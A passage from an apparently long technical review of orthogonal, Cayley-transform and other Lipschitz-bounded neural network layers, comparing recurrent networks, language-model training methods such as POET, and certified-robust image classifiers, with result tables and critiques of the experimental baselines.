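| Unitary, updated directly | 512 | 270,000 | 97.4 | 94.7 | 27.9 |

scoRNN was clearly better on scrambled pixels, with half the parameters of the best LSTM. The LSTM was slightly better when the pixels were in order, and faster than the larger scoRNN. The unitary network ran on different code, so its long training time may not be entirely due to the method. All the accuracies are the best that each network reached on the test set in 70 passes, which makes them slightly optimistic.

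Helfrich and colleagues also measured gradients on a task where the network adds two marked numbers in a sequence of 500. After 300 training updates, scoRNN's gradient shrank from about 10⁻³ at the last step of the sequence to 10⁻⁴ at the first, or only about 0.5% per step. This shrinkage must come from the activation, because multiplying by W preserves the gradient's length. The LSTM's gradient shrank steadily back through the sequence even at the start of training, and it shrank faster after 300 updates.

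The LSTM learned the adding task well at every length tested even though its measured gradient shrank, so a shrinking gradient does not always prevent learning. The measurement may also understate the LSTM's gradient, because gradients can also flow through its second internal memory. Exact orthogonality is not always necessary either. Rounding errors moved the directly updated matrix away from orthogonality on the digit task, but a network of the same kind still solved the copying task.

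### When the activation makes gradients explode

The complex version of scoRNN, by Maduranga and colleagues, keeps its weight matrix exactly unitary. On the digit task, its gradients nevertheless became NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as infinity times zero) before the end of the first pass through the data. The cause was modReLU, an activation that many unitary networks use. For a complex number z and a trainable bias b, it returns

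(|z| + b) · z/|z| if |z| + b ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

modReLU changes the size of z but keeps its direction. If z turns through a small angle, its tip moves along a circle of radius |z|, while the output moves along a circle of radius |z| + b. The activation therefore stretches this movement by a factor of 1 + b/|z|, which is 101 for b = 0.01 and |z| = 0.0001. As z approaches zero, the factor grows without limit.

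Programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, but with the constant that Maduranga and colleagues used, the slope at z = 0 is still about 4 when b = 0.01. Most digit images begin with blank pixels. If the network's initial state is zero, it stays zero until the first bright pixel, and each blank pixel can multiply the gradient by up to 4 in the backward pass. Just over 60 such steps could overflow 32-bit arithmetic.

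Making the initial state trainable and starting it at a small nonzero value avoided the problem. Keeping b at or below zero also removes it, but tended to make the network less accurate. In the real-valued scoRNN, z has no phase that can vary continuously, so the slope of modReLU is 0 or 1 everywhere except at zero. At zero, a positive b makes the output jump from −b to b, so the activation has no finite Lipschitz bound.

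With these changes, the complex network was the first to solve the copying task with a delay of 2,000. On scrambled digits it scored 94.9% with 16,000 parameters, compared with 94.3% for scoRNN, and the two tied at 96.2% with 69,000. In speech prediction with 200,000 parameters, its mean squared error was 1.67, compared with 2.39 for scoRNN and 8.86 for an LSTM. Helfrich and colleagues had reported 7.36 and 12.62 for scoRNN and LSTM networks of the same sizes, so the two papers probably calculated the error differently. The figures for two older unitary networks are identical in both papers, so comparing them with the other results in the later paper is doubtful.

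### Combining orthogonal matrices with gates

An orthogonal matrix keeps everything in memory, which is a disadvantage when a network has to forget irrelevant input. Mucllari and colleagues therefore put orthogonal matrices inside a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM. For each unit, a GRU computes

h_new = (1 − u)·h + u·c,

where the gate u lies between 0 and 1 and c is a candidate for the new value. If u is 0 the unit keeps its old value, and if u is 1 it takes the candidate. Their network, NC-GRU, computes c with an orthogonal matrix.

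When every gate is close to 0 or 1, one step can provably lengthen the gradient by a factor of at most about 2. This limit can be lowered to about √2, because each unit either keeps its old value or takes the new one, and neither group of units can lengthen a vector on its own. But √2 per step still allows growth by a factor of 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ over 100 steps. The limit is close to 1 only if the gates are all open or all closed, so the result does not rule out exploding gradients.

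The table gives the lowest error in each experiment. The NC-GRU in the table has one orthogonal matrix per layer.

| Task | LSTM | GRU | scoRNN | NC-GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, delay 1,000 | 0.0204 | 0.0204 | 0.00002 | 0.0090 |
| Picking symbols out of noise, length 400 | 0.0543 | 0.0523 | 0.0381 | 0.0088 |
| Counting unmatched brackets, length 200 | 0.0069 | 0.0015 | 0.0190 | 0.0002 |
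| Adding, length 400 | 0.0027 | 0.00001 | 0.1630 | 0.00001 |
| Predicting characters (bits each) | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.60 | 1.39 |
| Predicting words (perplexity) | 78.9 | 80.7 | 123.9 | 77.0 |

scoRNN was far better at copying, which requires perfect memory. NC-GRU did best or nearly best when the network also had to discard information. Making all three of the GRU's recurrent matrices orthogonal worked less well than making one or two of them orthogonal.

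Some of the baselines look weak. scoRNN's error of 0.163 on the adding task is close to the 0.167 that a network gets by always answering 1, although Helfrich and colleagues trained scoRNN successfully on sequences of length 400 and 750. Mucllari and colleagues trained A at a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate that Maduranga and colleagues used for scoRNN on this task. For word prediction, an earlier paper reported a GRU perplexity of 92.5, while Mucllari and colleagues reached 80.7 in their own run. That difference is three times NC-GRU's lead over the better GRU. These results support combining gates with orthogonal matrices, but they show only roughly how much the combination helps.

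### POET and the singular values of language models

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do not apply the same matrix hundreds of times, but they have many layers and their training can be unstable. POET writes each weight matrix as

W = R W₀ P,

where W₀ is random and fixed and training changes only the orthogonal matrices R and P. R and P leave the singular values of W₀ almost unchanged, while Qiu and colleagues found that ordinary training made some singular values large.

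W itself is not orthogonal. By default, POET starts from random columns rescaled to length 1. For a large matrix that is four times as tall as it is wide, this gives singular values from about 0.5 to 1.5.

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-type models on 30 to 50 billion tokens of web text. They compared POET with AdamW, the standard version of Adam for language models, and with GaLore, which saves memory by compressing gradients. The table gives perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. One version of POET rotates all coordinates in blocks of 256, and the other rotates a random half of the coordinates at a time.

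| Parameters | AdamW | GaLore | POET, blocks of 256 | POET, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 26.68 | 29.81 | 25.29 | 25.37 |
| 130 million | 20.82 | 22.35 | 19.88 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 16.78 | 17.99 | 16.27 | 15.95 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.73 | 18.33 | 14.56 | 13.70 |

On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the better version of POET trained 407 million parameters, a third as many as AdamW. With a smaller block size of 64, POET's perplexity was 18.28, much worse than AdamW's, so the method needs enough freedom to rotate the weights. After the first part of training, POET improved more slowly than AdamW, but it overtook AdamW later. On the smallest model, POET stayed ahead even when AdamW trained on almost twice as much text.

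The average cosine between a vector and its rotated version fell from 1 to between 0.60 and 0.65, then stayed there for about 80% of training while perplexity kept falling. Qiu and colleagues don't have a theoretical explanation for this pattern.

Much of POET's advantage may come from its starting weights. On the smallest model, POET with the usual random weights reached 26.22, 0.46 better than AdamW. Rescaling the columns of those weights improved this to 25.37, which accounts for about two-thirds of POET's total lead of 1.31. AdamW might have benefited from the same change. Setting all the singular values of W₀ to 1, which makes W semi-orthogonal, gave 27.29, worse than AdamW.

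The results are also indirect evidence of stability, because they are mainly perplexities and singular values rather than counts of failed runs or ranges of usable learning rates. Qiu and colleagues tried seven learning rates for AdamW but omitted warm-up, the usual initial period of low learning rates, and this omission may have hurt AdamW's performance. POET also needed gradient clipping to remain stable. The program clipped large gradients in all runs, and did so more strongly for ten steps after each merge of the rotations into the weights.

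### POET-X at larger scale

In the later POET-X experiments, Qiu and colleagues gave the baselines 5,000 steps of warm-up. They trained a model of about 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens and added two more optimizers, APOLLO and Muon. APOLLO is designed to save memory. Muon makes each update to a weight matrix approximately orthogonal but leaves the weights themselves unconstrained.

| Method | Perplexity | Memory (GB) |
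|---|---|---|
| Muon | 11.45 | 70.9 |
| POET-X, blocks of 512 | 12.05 | 68.5 |
| AdamW | 12.69 | 81.0 |
| POET-X, blocks of 256 | 12.76 | 60.6 |
| APOLLO | 12.97 | 80.6 |
| GaLore | 14.88 | 74.5 |

Muon did best even though Qiu and colleagues took its settings from published code but tried five learning rates for AdamW. This result shows that good training at this size does not require fixing the singular values of the weights. POET-X beat AdamW only with the larger blocks. POET-X also beat AdamW on two models of 1 billion parameters with a different design, Qwen3, by a small margin on an ordinary model (14.67 against 14.78) and a larger one on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (15.38 against 16.89).

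The memory saving is much clearer. For a model with 8 billion parameters and sequences of 1,024 tokens, AdamW needed 76.3 GB on one GPU. The most memory-efficient version of POET-X needed 27.9 GB with blocks of 256, and the original POET did not fit in 80 GB. POET-X could also train a 13-billion-parameter model on one GPU, which AdamW could not. Most of the saving comes from training fewer parameters, so gradients and Adam's running averages take less memory. LoRA, which does not use orthogonal matrices, needed 33.6 GB in the 8-billion-parameter test.

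On one processor, with sequences of 512 tokens, AdamW processed 7,600 tokens per second and the faster version of POET-X processed 5,360. On 64 processors, POET-X processed 286,000 tokens per second and AdamW 186,000. Each processor could hold a full copy of the POET-X model, while training with AdamW required dividing the model among several processors, which spent time exchanging data. The POET-X speeds are for blocks of 256. With blocks of 512, which gave better perplexity, POET-X was still faster than AdamW on 64 processors for sequences of 512 tokens, but about 8% slower for sequences of 2,048.

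### Mixing parallel residual streams

JPmHC applies the Cayley transform to the residual path of a transformer. Hyper-connections replace the usual single path, which passes a signal on unchanged, with several parallel streams. Each block computes

x_new = Hx + u·F(vᵀx),

where x holds the streams, v combines them into one input for the block F, u distributes the output among them, and H is the matrix that mixes the streams. Sengupta and colleagues make H approximately orthogonal with two fixed-point iterations of the Cayley transform.

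The orthogonal H is compared with a bistochastic H, which has non-negative entries and rows and columns that each add up to 1. A bistochastic matrix never lengthens a signal, and an earlier method used it successfully in a model with 27 billion parameters. But each matrix averages the streams a little. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) keeps the sum of two streams but shrinks their difference to 80%. After 24 such matrices, 0.5% of the difference remains, and after 84, less than a hundred-millionth. The streams then carry almost the same signal, so having several of them is of little use, a problem that orthogonal matrices do not have.

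Sengupta and colleagues tested bistochastic and orthogonal mixing matrices on two networks. The first was a 7-million-parameter model that solves ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It applies 84 mixing matrices in each training step. With bistochastic matrices, the streams had already collapsed at the start, with some differences between them shrinking by a factor of about 10⁴⁴. The orthogonal version scored 4 to 7 percentage points higher on the three main accuracy measures, and it matched the bistochastic version's final exact-match accuracy in 58% of the steps.

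However, each version had only one training run, and the reported results come from its best checkpoint for each measure. By the end of training, the gap in first-attempt accuracy had nearly closed, though gaps in other measures remained. The two versions also combined and distributed the streams differently, so the mixing matrices may not be the only cause of the differences in results.

The second network was a small language model with 12 layers and 24 mixing matrices. This time, the two versions differed only in the mixing matrix. Over three runs each, the average error was 3.23 with bistochastic matrices and 3.24 with orthogonal ones, so orthogonality did not help. Sengupta and colleagues had predicted this, because the bistochastic matrices started so close to the identity that they hardly averaged the streams.

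Applying strong weight decay to the parameters of the mixing matrices also made the language model's streams collapse. In two runs the collapse came after 86% of the training, measured by accumulated learning rate, compared with the 81–83% predicted by the theory. Contrary to another prediction, the bistochastic networks did not fall further behind an ordinary residual network as their streams collapsed further, so preserving the streams does not necessarily reduce the error.

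### What orthogonal weights leave uncontrolled

Orthogonal weights control only the linear part of a layer. In a deep ReLU network with random orthogonal weights, about half the units are off for a typical input, so each layer removes about half of the gradient's squared length. Over 100 layers, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 2⁵⁰. Multiplying the weights by √2 restores its average length, but the matrices then have norm √2 instead of 1. Replacing ReLU with the MaxMin activation prevents the shrinkage without changing the weights.

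In a residual network, the size of the blocks matters more than orthogonality. The ordinary residual path already multiplies the signal by the identity, which is orthogonal. For a simplified model with random, independent blocks and orthogonal mixing matrices, Sengupta and colleagues prove that the average squared stretch of the whole network is the product of (1 + σ²) over all blocks, where σ² is the average squared stretch of one block. With 100 blocks, the product is about 13,800 if σ² = 0.1 and 2.7 if σ² = 0.01. The blocks therefore need to be small enough for the network's depth, even when the mixing matrices are orthogonal.

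Normalization, like orthogonal weights, helps control the scale of activations and gradients. A normalization layer divides a vector by the typical size of its entries. If it directly follows a weight matrix that doubles every vector, it removes the factor of 2 in the forward pass and compensates for it in the backward pass. It cannot correct a matrix that stretches some directions much more than others, so constraining the singular values may still help. But the transformers in the POET and JPmHC experiments already had residual paths and normalization, and their baselines trained without orthogonal weights, so orthogonality had less to improve than in the early recurrent networks.

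### Exact, approximate and soft constraints

POET's training clearly depended on how close the matrices R and P were to orthogonal. They are only approximately orthogonal because POET truncates the series that produces them. With one term beyond the identity, training diverged. With two, three, four and five terms, the 130-million-parameter model reached perplexities of 22.56, 21.54, 20.22 and 20.19, so the fifth term made almost no difference.

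Qiu and colleagues recommended five terms for this reason. In POET-X they used three, and wrote that the small loss of orthogonality does not affect performance. The earlier figures do not support this in general, since three terms gave 7% higher perplexity than five. But POET-X used a learning rate a quarter as high, which keeps A smaller and makes three terms more accurate.

Keeping R and P close to orthogonal does not make the weights W orthogonal. POET did best when the singular values of W were spread out, and worst when they were all 1. The bistochastic matrices in the small language model worked as well as orthogonal ones, although they can shrink a signal. In Sahbi's experiment on hand actions, a penalty on uneven stretching gave much higher accuracy than orthogonal Cayley weights, though not as high as the best relaxed ones. Softer constraints can therefore match or beat exact orthogonality,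 at least when the goal is accuracy, but a robustness certificate still needs a valid norm bound.

A Lipschitz bound on the whole network may also prevent test error from rising partway through training. In image-classification experiments by Wang and Manchester, this rise occurred in an ordinary convolutional network but not in networks with a Lipschitz bound. Researchers use the term double descent when the error falls, rises and then falls again. One possible explanation is that a Lipschitz bound prevents the output from changing sharply between similar images, which makes it harder to fit mislabelled or unusual examples. This is a benefit for generalization rather than a remedy for vanishing or exploding gradients, since training error can fall smoothly while test error rises. It is also not specific to orthogonal weights, because the weight matrices in sandwich networks can have a wide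 range of singular values.

### Is the Cayley transform itself responsible?

Two methods that produce the same orthogonal matrix Q give the same network and the same gradients through its layers. They differ only in how an optimizer step changes Q, and in computing time and rounding error. The preserved gradients in scoRNN are therefore evidence for orthogonal matrices in general, not for the Cayley transform in particular.

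The recurrent experiments don't separate the effect of the Cayley transform from the effect of orthogonality. Helfrich and colleagues compared scoRNN with networks that build their matrices from many reflections or from many rotations that each act on two coordinates. But these networks had different sizes, some used complex numbers, and several of the accuracies came from other papers. On handwritten digits read one pixel at a time in order, a network with 256 units and a matrix built from reflections reached 97.2%, and a scoRNN with 170 units reached 97.3%.

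Mucllari and colleagues trained the same network with different methods of computing the inverse in the Cayley transform. On the bracket-counting task, approximating the inverse with a truncated series gave a clearly lower error than computing it directly with a least-squares routine. There is no obvious reason for a less exact inverse to improve training, so the difference may reflect random variation or a problem with the least-squares routine.

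Li and Shen compared the Cayley transform with the matrix exponential, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the choice of map. They found only small differences, but they made the comparison when merging trained networks, not during training. A direct test of training stability would start every method from the same Q and tune the learning rate separately for each, because equal steps in the free parameters rotate Q by different amounts depending on the method.

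## Training and certifying an image classifier

A certified classifier needs large margins as well as a known Lipschitz bound. Trockman and Kolter trained their classifiers with the procedure below. Wang and Manchester later used nearly the same procedure for sandwich networks, but without residual connections and with a different activation.

1. Choose a Lipschitz bound L for the whole network.
2. Use Cayley layers or sandwich layers throughout.
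3. In an orthogonal network, use MaxMin as the activation.
4. Leave out batch normalization.
5. Turn each residual connection into a weighted average.
6. Train the scale of the free weights separately from their direction.
7. Train with a loss that rewards large margins.
8. Compute the safe radius of each test image from its scores.

### Building the network

Trockman and Kolter multiply each layer of an m-layer network by L^(1/m) to give the network a Lipschitz bound of L. With seven layers and L = 0.85, the factor is about 0.977. A sandwich network instead multiplies its input and its output by √L.

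Every layer must satisfy its bound, because a single ordinary layer of norm 5 in an otherwise 1-Lipschitz network raises the network's bound to 5 and cuts every certified radius to a fifth. Pooling layers also affect the network's bound. Averaging the four pixels of a 2×2 square has norm 1/2, so a network can double the result and still be 1-Lipschitz. Trockman and Kolter did this in their residual networks, because each pooling layer would otherwise halve the largest slope the network can reach. *Orthogonium* now provides fully connected and convolutional orthogonal layers for PyTorch.

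MaxMin avoids the shrinking gradients that ReLU causes, and Trockman and Kolter found it more effective than ReLU. The guarantee for sandwich layers does not cover MaxMin, and Wang and Manchester used ReLU by default.

Batch normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation over a batch of images, then multiplies it by a trained factor. If a channel's standard deviation is 0.1, the division multiplies that channel by ten, and the network's Lipschitz bound may grow by the same factor. Orthogonal layers already keep signals at a steady scale, which is much of the purpose of batch normalization.

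An ordinary residual block, x + f(x), can double the Lipschitz bound, so eight of them can have a bound of 256. Trockman and Kolter replace the sum with αf(x) + (1 − α)x, where α is a trained number between 0 and 1. The bound of this average is at most α + (1 − α) = 1. However, the average can shrink a change in the input even if f is orthogonal. If f rotates the change by 90° and α = 0.5, the block's output changes by only 0.71 times as much as its input. Eight such blocks would leave 6% of the original change, but the certificate would still have to be calculated as if all of it remained.

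Changing the variance of the starting weights made a significant difference only when it changed by orders of magnitude. Trockman and Kolter suspect this is partly because they trained the scale of the free weights separately, which also made learning easier.

### A loss that rewards margins

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. It depends on score differences but not on the Lipschitz bound, so its gradient can stay large for too long or fade too early. With L = 1, a margin of 0.20 is enough to certify an image at radius 36/255. If the correct class leads nine equal rivals by 0.20, softmax gives it a probability of only 12%, so the gradient is still large even though the image is already certified at that radius. When the scores are larger, the gradient can be too small instead. *Improved deterministic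 l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) points out that it fades once the cross-entropy is small, even if the network could still learn larger margins.

Trockman and Kolter use a hinge loss, which penalizes the correct class whenever its lead over a rival is less than a target of

√2·L·ε₀.

The loss is zero once the safe radius reaches ε₀. They set ε₀ = 0.5, so for L = 1 the target margin is 0.71. An image with a margin of 0.50 is already safe at the test radius of 36/255, but its loss stays positive until the margin grows by another 0.21. Training for a radius larger than the test radius makes sense because margins are usually smaller on new images than on training images. A larger ε₀ gives more robustness but less accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy).

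Cross-entropy also works with some changes. For their certified networks, Wang and Manchester subtract an offset of 2.12 from the correct class's score, which requires a larger margin over the other classes, and divide all the scores by a "temperature" of 0.25, which makes their differences four times as large. At L = 1, the offset corresponds to a radius of 1.5. Singla and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the safe radius from the loss, but only for correctly classified images. On CIFAR-10, this raised one network's certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 31.1% to 35.5% and lowered its clean accuracy from 77.4% to 76.4%.

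### Which bound goes into the certificate

After training, a program computes the constrained weights once, runs the network on each test image and divides the margin by √2·L. Since the perturbation acts on the pixels, L must be a Lipschitz bound for the whole map from pixels to scores.

Many programs normalize each image by subtracting the average colour and dividing each colour channel by its standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't affect distances, but on CIFAR-10 the division can lengthen a perturbation by a factor of about 4.1. A 1-Lipschitz network that receives normalized images therefore has a Lipschitz bound of about 4.1 with respect to the original images. A certificate that ignored this would overstate every radius by the same factor. With the correct bound, the margin needed to certify a radius of 36/255 rises from 0.20 to 0.82. Trockman and Kolter got their best certified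 results without normalization, and Wang and Manchester also removed it for theirs.

The last layer allows a more precise certificate. Let h be the output of the layer before it, and let class i have the score wᵢᵀh + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a row of the last weight matrix. If everything up to h has bound L, a perturbation δ moves h by at most L‖δ‖. It can therefore change the difference between the scores of classes l and i by at most ‖wₗ − wᵢ‖·L‖δ‖. If sₗ is the winning score, the prediction is safe up to a radius of

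min over all rivals i of (sₗ − sᵢ) / (L·‖wₗ − wᵢ‖).

*LipNeXt* (2026) likewise defines the radius for several classes as the smallest of the two-class radii. The rows of an orthogonal last layer have length 1 and are perpendicular, so every distance ‖wₗ − wᵢ‖ is √2 and the formula gives the usual certificate.

Singla and colleagues argue that perpendicular rows in the last layer are a disadvantage when there are many classes, because turning one row to learn its class forces the other rows to turn too. Their normalization keeps each row at length 1 but lets it point in any direction. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this raised one network's clean accuracy from 42.9% to 47.7% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 28.8% to 33.5%. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

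With last-layer normalization, the program has to use the actual distances between rows. For a lead of 0.30 and L = 1, the radius is 0.30 if the two rows are 60° apart, 0.21 if they are perpendicular and 0.15 if they are opposite. A class other than the runner-up may limit the radius. If the runner-up trails by 0.30 and its row is at distance 1, it allows a radius of 0.30, but a class that trails by 0.40 with a row at distance 1.8 reduces the radius to 0.22.

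Singla and colleagues found that without the length limit, the rows often grew long, which made the certified radii small. Even with the limit, the whole network may not be 1-Lipschitz, as Wang and Manchester note. For example, if the last matrix has 100 identical rows of length 1, its norm is 10. The pairwise certificate remains valid because it does not use that norm, but dividing the margin by √2 could overstate the radius by up to 41%.

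### The 2021 results on CIFAR-10

Trockman and Kolter compared several constructions in the same network of four convolutions and three fully connected layers. The table gives percentages of the test images, averaged over five training runs. The last two columns are for perturbations of size 36/255.

| Layers | Clean | Correct after AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 75.33 | 65.13 | 59.16 |
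| BCOP | 75.11 | 64.62 | 58.29 |
| RKO | 74.47 | 66.10 | 57.50 |

AutoAttack is a set of programs that search for a perturbation that changes the network's prediction. If they find one, the image is not safe at that radius. If they fail, a better attack might still succeed, so accuracy after an attack is an upper limit on the share of images that the network classifies correctly and robustly. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. For the Cayley network, the true share lies between 59.16% and 65.13%, which leaves about 600 of the 10,000 test images undecided. A simpler attack that followed the gradient for ten steps gave a looser upper limit of 67.66%.

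RKO, which constrains only the reshaped kernel, had the highest accuracy under attack but the lowest certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy lies between 57.50% (certified) and 66.10% (under attack). The Cayley network's range falls entirely within this one, so the results do not show which network is more robust, although the Cayley network has the higher certified accuracy.

The Cayley network's certified accuracy was only 0.87 percentage points higher than BCOP's. Trockman and Kolter chose each method's learning rate by its accuracy on the test images, so all the figures are slightly optimistic. With 5×5 kernels and three times as many channels, certified accuracy rose to 61.13% for Cayley and 60.55% for BCOP. Making the Cayley network eight times wider gave 61.03%, and each pass through the data took eight times as long as at triple width.

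These were the best results for deterministic certificates at the time. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, later surpassed them with 67.13%, using convolutions based on the matrix exponential.

Residual networks did not improve certified accuracy, but they did much better under attack. With normalized inputs, a wide residual network with Cayley layers had 82.99% clean accuracy and 73.16% accuracy under AutoAttack. The shrinkage from averaging in residual blocks could explain this contrast, since it makes the certificate underestimate robustness without making the network easier to attack. Trockman and Kolter did not test this explanation.

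In a smaller residual network without a robustness certificate, replacing ordinary convolutions with Cayley convolutions raised accuracy under attack from 68.20% to 71.17% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.22% to 81.70%.

### Choosing L

The choice of L does not by itself change which safe radii a network can achieve. With ReLU or MaxMin, multiplying a layer's input and biases by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A network with bound L therefore computes exactly L times the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network with the same design and rescaled biases. Rescaling the scores does not change the safe radii.

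If the hinge loss's target also scales with L, changing L only rescales the whole loss, which has little effect on training with Adam. L matters only when the target is fixed or the loss has a fixed scale, as cross-entropy does. With a fixed target, the hinge loss reaches zero once the radius is target/(√2·L), so lowering L has the same effect as raising ε₀.

The results for the Cayley network are consistent with this explanation. The table combines runs on raw and normalized images, and the bound is 4.1 times as large for the normalized images. The second column is based on the assumption that the target stayed at 0.71.

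| Bound from pixels to scores | Radius demanded | Clean | After AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.59 | 74.35 | 65.00 | 59.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 75.33 | 65.13 | 59.16 |
| 3.5 (normalized) | 0.14 | 79.55 | 62.67 | 41.97 |
| 4.1 (normalized) | 0.12 | 79.87 | 62.02 | 38.67 |

Reducing the Lipschitz bound from 4.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raises certified accuracy by 20.5 points. Accuracy under attack rises by only 3 points, so most of the certified gain probably comes from proving more of the network's robustness rather than from greater resistance to attacks. At a bound of 4.1, the loss would require a radius of only 0.12, less than the tested radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.14. Trockman and Kolter trained the normalized networks for accuracy with and without attacks, not for certified accuracy, so other settings may also have differed.

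Going from 1 to 0.85 raises certified accuracy by less than a point and lowers clean accuracy by about a point. The best bound depends on the radius. Wang and Manchester trained CIFAR-10 networks with bounds of 1, 10 and 100, not counting the factor of 4.1 from normalization. For attacks of size 72/255 and 108/255, the smallest bound was best for every type of layer except AOL. On unaltered images, a suitable bound made every type except AOL more accurate than an unconstrained network, but too small a bound reduced accuracy.

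A small bound can reduce certified accuracy as well. In the MNIST experiments with LipKernel, raising the bound from 1 to 4 increased both clean and certified accuracy. A practical approach is therefore to fix L at 1 and tune ε₀, or the offset and temperature, for the radius that matters, using images separate from the test set.

### Does orthogonality matter, or control of L?

Trockman and Kolter were surprised by how similar the four best methods were after they adjusted each network's bound. They suggested that the benefit of their layer may come from controlling the Lipschitz constant rather than from orthogonality itself.

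Trockman and Kolter's figures support this idea if control means a tight bound. At L = 0.85, the Cayley network has almost the same clean accuracy as RKO at L = 1 (74.35% and 74.47%), but its certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher. They also searched for the steepest slopes near the images and found averages of 0.648 for this Cayley network and 0.667 for RKO. The two networks are therefore about equally steep near the images, but the certificate divides by 0.85 for the Cayley network and by 1 for RKO. Orthogonal layers thus seem to help by bringing the provable bound closer to the actual slope.

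Orthogonality also preserves gradients, but the experiment could not show much about this advantage because a seven-layer network hardly needs it. Trockman and Kolter expected the advantage to appear in deeper networks, though Singla and Feizi's results give this little support. Their baseline networks used orthogonal convolutions and gradient-preserving activations, yet certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 63.3% with about 20 layers to 55.7% with about 40. Using a new type of pooling and replacing the last layer with a small nonlinear network raised these accuracies to 66.5% and 65.5%. This removed most of the drop, but the deeper network was still no better than the shallower one.

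### Sandwich networks and more classes

In 2023, Wang and Manchester reported certified results on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They set the Lipschitz bound to 1 and used last-layer normalization. The table compares their networks with SLL, the residual layer with a built-in bound.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
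|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich | 26 million | 46.3 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| | SLL, small | 41 million | 44.9 | 34.7 | 20.9 |
| | SLL, extra large | 236 million | 46.5 | 36.5 | 22.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Sandwich | 39 million | 33.4 | 24.7 | 13.4 |
| | SLL, small | 167 million | 26.6 | 19.5 | 10.4 |
| | SLL, extra large | 1.1 billion | 32.1 | 23.0 | 12.3 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the sandwich network did better than an SLL network with 28 times as many parameters. On CIFAR-100, it did about as well as the small SLL network and worse than the largest one. The SLL figures come from the paper that introduced SLL, so differences in training may explain part of the gaps. The comparison also includes no orthogonal network, so it does not show how much certified accuracy sandwich layers add over ordinary Cayley layers on these datasets.

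Wang and Manchester compared the two under AutoAttack in a separate experiment, with normalized inputs and no last-layer normalization. The table shows accuracy under attacks of size 36/255 for the largest CIFAR-100 networks and the medium-sized Tiny-ImageNet networks.

| Data | Orthogonal | SLL | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 48.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 26.0 | 24.6 | 29.9 |

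Sandwich layers performed best in both cases and also had the highest clean accuracy. As in the square-wave test, though, ReLU may have limited the orthogonal networks' performance.

On CIFAR-100, the 48.5% accuracy under attack is an upper limit on one network's robust accuracy, and the 35.3% certified accuracy is a lower limit on another's. The network that scored 48.5% had a Lipschitz bound of 2 with respect to its normalized inputs, or about 8 with respect to the raw pixels. Certifying one of its predictions at a radius of 36/255 would take a margin of about 1.6, eight times what a 1-Lipschitz network needs. Wang and Manchester give no certified accuracy for this network.

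## How Cayley layers compare with other Lipschitz-bounded layers

Many other designs turn free parameters into a layer with a Lipschitz bound of 1. The table lists nine of them alongside the Cayley layer, mostly following the formulas that Brau and colleagues collected. V is the matrix of free parameters, A = V − Vᵀ, and σ is ReLU. D is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/√rᵢ, where rᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of VᵀV.

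| Layer | Formula | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal | One inverse per frequency |
| BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterization) | Repeat V ← V(I + ½(I − VᵀV)), then combine 2k − 1 such matrices into a k×k kernel | Orthogonal in the limit | Many matrix products in training |
| AOC (adaptive orthogonal convolution) | BCOP kernels combined with orthogonal reshaped kernels | Orthogonal in the limit | Similar to BCOP |
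| SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ... | Orthogonal in the limit | Several convolutions per layer, even after training |
| LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) | Orthogonal in the limit | About ten iterations per frequency, and much memory |
| Cholesky | VL⁻ᵀ, where VᵀV = LLᵀ and L is triangular | Orthogonal | A factorization and a triangular solve |
| AOL (almost-orthogonal Lipschitz) | VD | Norm at most 1 | Convolving the kernel with itself |
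| CPL (convex potential layer) | x − (2/‖V‖²)Vᵀσ(Vx + b) | 1-Lipschitz | Two convolutions and an estimate of ‖V‖ |
| SLL (semidefinite-programming-based Lipschitz layer) | x − 2VD²σ(Vᵀx + b) | 1-Lipschitz | Two convolutions and AOL's rescaling |
| BRO (block reflector orthogonal) | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, with V tall | Orthogonal | One smaller inverse per frequency |

AOC extends BCOP with kernels whose patches do not overlap. For such kernels, orthogonalizing the reshaped kernel makes the whole convolution orthogonal, so AOC supports strides directly. AOC is the default convolution in the Orthogonium library.

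Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (AOL), rescale the columns of V instead of orthogonalizing it. They multiply V by a positive diagonal matrix D, where each diagonal entry of D⁻² is the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of VᵀV. Each diagonal entry of D⁻² − VᵀV then equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which makes this symmetric matrix positive semidefinite. So ‖Vx‖ ≤ ‖D⁻¹x‖ for every x, and replacing x with Dx gives ‖VDx‖ ≤ ‖x‖. For example, if V has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the singular values of VD are 1 and 0.41. If the columns of V are perpendicular, VD is exactly orthogonal, and trained AOL weights are close to orthogonal.

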